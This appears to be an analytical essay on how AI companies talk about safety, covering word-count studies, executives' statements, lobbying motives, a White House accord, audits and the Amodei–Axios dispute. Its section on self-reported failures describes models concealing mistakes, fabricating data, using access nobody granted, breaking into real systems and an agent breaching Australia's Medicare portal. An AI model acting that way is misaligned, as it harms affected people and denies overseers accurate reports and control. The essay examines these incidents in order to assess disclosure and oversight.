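Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI absorbed ethics into a narrower idea of safety, and they call this "ethics-washing", in which ethical language protects a company's reputation without limiting what it does. The word counts support the first claim much better than the second, because OpenAI can hardly be using ethical language as cover if it almost never uses the word "ethics". "Safety-washing" would fit better, but that charge needs evidence that the company's conduct stayed the same, which a word count can't provide.

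Counting words has other problems. A company can write at length about bias or lost jobs without using the word "ethics". Mentions of "policy" surged in 2017 mainly because AI researchers use it as a technical term for the rule a trained system uses to choose its actions.

Aaronson and Moreno (2025) found a similar pattern in a smaller study, *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, which covered technical reports from OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer DeepSeek. They searched nearly 98,000 words and found 391 uses of terms connected with responsible AI. Of these, 184 were "safety" or "safe", 4 were "ethics" or its variants, and none were "human rights". DeepSeek used "safety" only once, so almost all the mentions of safety came from OpenAI and Google.

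*Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) checked public documents from 200 of the world's largest listed companies against a list of 24 AI risks. Of the companies that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination, but only 15% acknowledged misalignment. The sample didn't include OpenAI or Anthropic because neither was listed when the researchers drew it. One possible reason is that discrimination is already illegal in many countries, so a listed company's lawyers have good reason to mention it.

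The US government has since added to the confusion. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that on 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" wherever the law allows. Under the order, an ordinary chatbot on a government website could count as super intelligence, while campaigners use "superintelligence" for the far more capable systems they want to ban. A voter who heard that the White House had an accord on super intelligence might reasonably think the government had responded to the campaign for a ban.

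### Do executives speak more mildly in public?

Jacob Coxon, who had worked at two AI labs, said that senior staff at the labs sound calmer in the press than in private. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) describes an Axios report in which more than two dozen people familiar with discussions at Anthropic and OpenAI said that employees were asking whether some internal models could ever be released safely. Both accounts are testimony. Documents would be better evidence, but few have become public, and those few support different conclusions.

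The OpenAI emails that The New York Times obtained are the most damaging evidence. According to Basu, the newspaper reported that executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. But the executives may have thought the warnings were exaggerated, in which case their calm public statements were sincere but their judgement was poor.

Basu also reports that Anthropic's prospectus for investors, which leaked before the company's stock market debut, included a warning that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The wording is strong, but investors can sue over a risk that a prospectus leaves out, so lawyers tend to include everything, and the warning as quoted gives no probability or date. If executives are holding something back, it may be how likely they think a catastrophe is and how soon it could happen. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within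 a decade drew so much attention partly because company documents seldom contain such numbers.

Two other documents are more embarrassing than informative. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that a lawsuit revealed an old Anthropic slide describing the company's vision for a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". Her article doesn't name the slide's author or give its exact date, and the phrase could be a joke. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported on a leaked memo in which Dario Amodei expressed disdain for Sam Altman. The memo suggests that Amodei is ruder about rivals in private, but not that he hides his opinion of AI's danger.

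Amodei has sometimes been less careful in public than his staff wanted. *The AI CEO fighting Trump over the future of technology*, a 2025 Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, reports that he ignored policy advisers who suggested toning down his opposition to Trump's AI agenda. But in *The Adolescence of Technology*, his essay on the dangers of AI, he argues that people who discuss those dangers must avoid "doomerism". His calm tone is therefore partly a choice he has explained openly, but it still makes it hard for readers to tell how worried he is.

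The documents confirm that at least one company kept specific safety concerns to itself. They don't show that executives privately expect catastrophe while publicly denying it. Checking that would require comparing dated internal forecasts with what the same people said in public that week. Lawsuits are probably the most likely way for such forecasts to become public.

### Marketing, shutting out rivals and "why build it?"

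In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that suit one company and burden its competitors. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, understood Sacks to mean that talk of AI safety was just a commercial tactic.

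People who distrust the labs often combine this accusation with two others, although the three rest on different assumptions.

| Argument | What it assumes about executives | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing charge: warnings make the product seem powerful | They don't really believe the warnings | Warnings that cost the company business |
| Shutting out rivals: warnings lead to rules that competitors can't meet | They want an advantage, whatever they believe | Support for rules that fall mainly on themselves |
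| "If you believe this, why build it?" | They do believe the warnings | Good evidence that the world would be in more danger without them |

The marketing charge and the accusation of recklessness behind "why build it?" can't both be true of the same executive, because the marketing charge implies that the executive is only pretending to be worried. A critic can still present them as a dilemma by arguing that either the warnings are insincere or the company is knowingly building something that might kill people.

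The marketing charge has some support. In November 2025, CBS News' *Why Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei spends so much time warning* noted that Anthropic's habit of publicising its models' failures did not seem to have hurt its bottom line. But this does not show that the publicity increased sales, and the 300,000 businesses using Claude may mostly have wanted help writing code. The charge also fits poorly with Anthropic's public opposition to Trump's AI policy, which, according to Mint, put billions of dollars in possible government contracts at risk.

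The labs disagree about what to warn about. In May 2026, Chris Olah of Anthropic told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labour on a very large scale, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said a jobs apocalypse was unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) described the companies as "trading in hype and doom". Both statements could be marketing aimed at different customers. But if alarm and reassurance both count as evidence of marketing, then probably anything a chief executive says would count too.

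Albergotti, who has long experience judging corporate claims, thought Clark and Amodei were sincere. This impression is not proof, but it fits the evidence better than the idea that they invented the danger.

The charge about rivals is harder to dismiss, because a person can sincerely fear AI and still prefer rules that help their own company. By mid-July 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published calls for regulation within a five-week period, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Later that month, Amodei asked for mandatory safety testing and tighter controls on chips and distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers). Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) explains that chips and distillation were helping China develop powerful models that anyone can download.

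Those controls would hurt companies whose cheap models compete with Claude, so suspicion is reasonable. There is less reason to suspect mandatory testing, because Anthropic would have to undergo it too. State laws such as California's apply only to large developers, so they are a poor way to keep out small ones. An outsider can learn more by checking who must comply with a proposed rule than by guessing why a company supports it.

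Critics had already joked about the suspicion that AI developers who call for a pause want it only for their rivals. Transformer's *A Fable about the future of power* collected reactions to Anthropic's release of its Fable model in June 2026, including "They didn't mean pause AI research, they meant pause your AI research".

The remaining question is why anyone who believes the warnings would build AI. Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety whom Albergotti quotes, agrees that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried. He thinks their sincerity makes matters worse, because a company that warns of disaster and builds anyway "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating him, suggested that Anthropic tell the government it would be better if no company were progressing towards superintelligence.

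Developers answer that if every careful person refused to build AI, only careless people would be left to do it. This argument justifies a particular lab only if powerful AI is coming anyway, the lab is more careful than its rivals, and its work doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel out the benefit of that care.

The first condition is plausible, since no single lab could stop the others by closing. The second has modest support. Anthropic came first in the latest AI Safety Index, but with a C-plus, and its models have broken into other organisations' systems during tests. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a February 2026 interview in which Amodei admitted that the company struggles to balance safety with commercial pressure.

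The third condition is the weakest part of the answer. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had studied the inner workings of its models amid "fierce commercial competition" and published the results so that others could benefit. This work contributes to safety. But each strong model Anthropic sells gives OpenAI and Google a reason to move faster, and nobody has a good way to weigh the two effects.

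Even if all three conditions hold, the answer only justifies building while others refuse to stop. It gives a lab no reason to oppose a rule that would stop everyone. Amodei seems to accept this. In a New York Times interview in February, he said he would be "all for" a verified slowdown by the United States and China, even if his company had to slow down, although he doubted either country would give up so much money and military power. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that racing forward at all costs seemed absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

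A developer that believes its own defence should lobby hard for binding rules, but Sacks treats that lobbying as evidence of a plot. A sincere lab and a scheming one would both ask for regulation. The difference should show later, when a proposed rule delays the lab's own product and the lab has to decide whether to keep supporting the rule.

### When a company reports its own failures

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI announced a new process for reporting misbehaviour by its models and disclosed six cases (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In some of them, models had concealed mistakes, made up data or used access nobody had given them. The company admitted that its earlier disclosures had been too irregular. It said it was changing because decisions about AI should draw on evidence that outsiders "can examine for themselves" (IT-Online (2026), in *OpenAI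 discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework*).

OpenAI prioritises new kinds of misbehaviour and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. It also chose to publish cases before fully fixing the problem, according to Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception*. These rules are sensible for helping other developers, but they make the reports useless for estimating how common such behaviour is, a limitation OpenAI acknowledged (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). When it published four more cases in October, readers could not tell whether the models were behaving worse or the company was looking harder.

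In a longer analysis, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic examined the four cases in which Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had behaved recklessly and ignored signs that their surroundings were real, rather than blaming the error alone. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases, but it was assessing its own product, and the four cases did not include a separate incident that British government testers had reported.

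In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached a portal for data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, much later than it should have. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

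Late disclosure can mean that a company kept quiet or that it didn't know. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI rated two of the October cases "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months afterwards. Keeping quiet would be a problem with honesty, but taking months to notice would be a problem with monitoring, which may be more worrying in a business that sells increasingly independent agents.

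The same report can strike one reader as openness and another as an admission of guilt. The Fortune headline *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) suggests both. Financial Express described the September reports as part of OpenAI's preparations for its delayed stock market listing, which makes the openness look like marketing.

Nobody seems to have tested how audiences react to these disclosures, but the three cases support some reasonable guesses. A company probably earns more trust when it discloses a failure voluntarily, tells the people affected before the press, and explains its own part in what went wrong. Even a frank report will sound like a confession if the victim has waited three months for it.

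Voluntary reporting also puts developers that disclose incidents at a disadvantage. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October, according to Forlini, so it looks worse than a developer that has published none, even if the other developer's models misbehave more often. A rule requiring every large lab to report incidents within a fixed time would remove that disadvantage.

### How "turn it over" became "surrender free will"

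The dispute between Axios and Dario Amodei in November 2026 shows what happens when a long answer is reduced to a headline. It began with the New York Times interview in February, recorded in a rough machine transcript, Sozai's *Anthropic's CEO*. The interviewer pointed out that courts could one day replace a human judge with Claude but might choose not to. Amodei agreed, saying that "in many cases, we do want to stay in charge", even where humans on average make worse decisions. He then made an exception for life-critical and safety-critical cases, where "we really want to turn it over".

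On 25 November, Axios published Madison Mills's article about a split among AI leaders. She began fairly carefully, writing that a common view inside Anthropic was that humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. The page title changed this to surrendering "human agency", and the headline to "surrendering human free will". The headline's phrase came from unnamed critics' argument that handing over some decisions would put humanity on a slippery slope.

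Mills did include Amodei's remark about wanting to stay in charge, so the article was fairer than its headline. But her examples of where he thinks people should step back included his 2024 prediction that AI systems would lead research projects and give orders to humans, and his description of one possible future economy. Predicting something is different from recommending it, as Dean Ball of OpenAI pointed out in the same article. He called the expectation of a handover "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, but added that people don't always think it would be good.

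Amodei replied on X the same day. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces his post, in which he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea" and said the case against autocracy applies to it word for word. He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and said his view on that was mixed.

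This was a good answer to the headline, but it only partly answered the article. Mills had reported what some Anthropic employees believe, citing people familiar with internal discussions, but Amodei wrote only about his own beliefs. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*, an AFP report, adds that he did not address his earlier remarks. That is slightly unfair, because he did defend a comment about autonomous weapons that Axios had quoted. He did not explain the words "turn it over", although his point about tasks that save lives probably covers them.

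Axios stood by its story. Its spokesperson told Newsweek that Axios had covered Anthropic's response at length, but the story included only one sentence from Anthropic's spokesperson.

The next headlines attributed the opposite position to Amodei. Castro's Newsweek headline described him as warning against handing control to AI, so someone who skimmed the news that Wednesday could have seen him presented first as the leading advocate of a handover and then as its opponent, although his opinion had not changed.

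Both sides also had something to gain. Anthropic had gone public the week before, and its shares dipped below their IPO-day price that Wednesday, as Mills (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Altman and Alexandr Wang of Meta had argued for human control earlier in the month. In June, Joshua Achiam, who has worked on safety at OpenAI, had joked that anyone who wanted a "machine God" to watch over humanity should vote for Anthropic.

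Amodei accused some rival chief executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. This is the charge of safety-washing, made by one developer against others. It has some force, since all the big labs sell increasingly independent agents, but Amodei also argued that Anthropic's products do not differ materially from theirs. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei.

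The argument over free will drew attention away from a harder question: whether a society can hand over control to AI one task at a time. A hospital might let AI decide which patients to treat first, and a bank might let it decide who gets a loan, without anyone voting to be governed by it. Amodei's distinction between governing and doing tasks is clear for a self-driving car but much less clear for the hospital.

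Amodei did say that one task, building the next generation of AI, needs limits, but he did not say where the limit should be. AFP reported this statement alongside Anthropic's filing for investors, in which the company said that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September and that each version speeds up work on the next.

### Could outside audits make the White House accord believable?

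The White House accord of 29 September 2026 was short, but its supporters disagreed about what it meant. Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, as if the matter were largely settled, while Amodei stressed that it was only "a start", according to Basu. Trump compared it to a constitution. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting without signing, as Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports, although Microsoft had made the voluntary commitments of 2023.

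Each company's promise to bring in an independent auditor or evaluator is the one most likely to persuade sceptics. If auditors do their job, the public no longer has to decide whether Altman or Amodei is sincere, because someone without a stake in the product has checked what the company did.

The accord is vague about how this would work. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or testing method and leaves the companies to develop standards together. A company could therefore choose an auditor that depends on its fees. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, which quotes much of the accord, says that auditors will report to a committee of the company's board but mentions no duty to publish their findings.

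Another weakness is that the auditor assesses whether a company's safeguards work as intended, so a company that intended them to do very little could pass. The same problem arises with the thin safety document that Anthropic wrote to comply with California's law.

Helen Toner, the former OpenAI board member, argued in June that any check a company must pass before releasing a model will face heavy pressure to be quick. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that she instead proposes assessing the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not they are about to be released. That would also cover models that a lab uses internally, such as the ones that broke into Hugging Face. Amodei had called for mandatory testing and audits earlier that month.

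The accord's signatories accept that "it may make sense" to turn these steps into law eventually. Climate reporting suggests that legal requirements can help. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of a British rule requiring listed companies to report their greenhouse gas emissions. After the rule took effect, those companies cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar European companies. But unlike emissions, which are measured in tonnes, the chance of losing control of an AI system has no agreed unit.

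Auditors could start with facts that are easier to establish. They could check whether a company ran the tests it had promised, whether a safeguard was in place on the day a model went on sale, how many incidents staff recorded, and how long the company waited before telling the victims. In the Medicare case, an auditor with access to OpenAI's records could tell Australians when the company first knew.
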